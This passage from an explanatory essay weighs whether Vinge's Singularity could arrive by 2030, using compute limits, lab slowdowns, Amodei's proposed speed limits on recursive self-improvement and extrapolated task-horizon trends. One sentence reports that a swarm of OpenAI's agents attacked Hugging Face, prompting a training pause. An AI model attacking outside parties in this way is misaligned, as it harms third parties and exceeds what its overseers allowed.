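
times as many chips every year. If each chip draws the same power, a site that needs 100 megawatts today would need about 50,000 in ten years, roughly the output of 50 large nuclear reactors. Somebody also has to manufacture the chips, and new factories take years to build.

Harder problems could slow progress too. As in chip design, AI research may need ever more effort to keep up the same rate of improvement, and AI systems may supply that effort. In that case, a company's agents would do more and more of the work while the pace of improvement hardly changed. Heavy use of AI inside OpenAI is therefore weak evidence of acceleration. Its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, 62% more than in September, but usage only measures the effort going into research.

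People could also decide to slow down. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after a swarm of its agents attacked the company Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI paused training its latest models, according to the Associated Press. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk backed Amodei's call to slow down that month. President Trump and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, opposed it.

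On 30 November, Amodei (2026) became more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing laws that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it to improve later ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

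The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the promise hopelessly inadequate, and the arithmetic supports this. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate the start of full self-improvement from dangerous capabilities. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, during which Anthropic could keep using the previous models for research. On the same assumption, even the law that Amodei proposes would add only 12 to 18 months. A voluntary wait also doesn't slow competitors.

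### Vinge's range with four years left

The trends of 2026 give very different results when extended through 2030, the last year of Vinge's range. The table extends each trend by four years, counting 2,000 hours as a year of work.

| Horizon in 2026 | Doubles every | Horizon after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (METR's tasks, 50% success) | 4 months | 33 working years |
| 16 hours (METR's tasks, 50% success) | 7 months | 11 working months |
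| 2.2 hours (OpenAI's research tasks, 50% success) | 5 months | 10 working months |
| 16 minutes (OpenAI's research tasks, 80% success) | 19 months | about an hour and a half |

A system that could do 33 years of a programmer's work would be a strong candidate for the event Vinge predicted, although it would still have to surpass people at judging arguments and choosing research questions, where the models METR tested fell short. A system that needed supervision after an hour and a half would be far from qualifying. Vinge's forecast is more plausible now than in 2010, when nobody could point to measured progress of this kind, but the evidence doesn't yet show which row is correct.

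If the event does come by 2030, historians might well trace it to the change in training compute around 2010. They could also choose 2024, when measured capabilities began to improve faster, or the summer of 2026, as Amodei does. All three dates mark faster growth in AI rather than the start of the Singularity in Vinge's sense.
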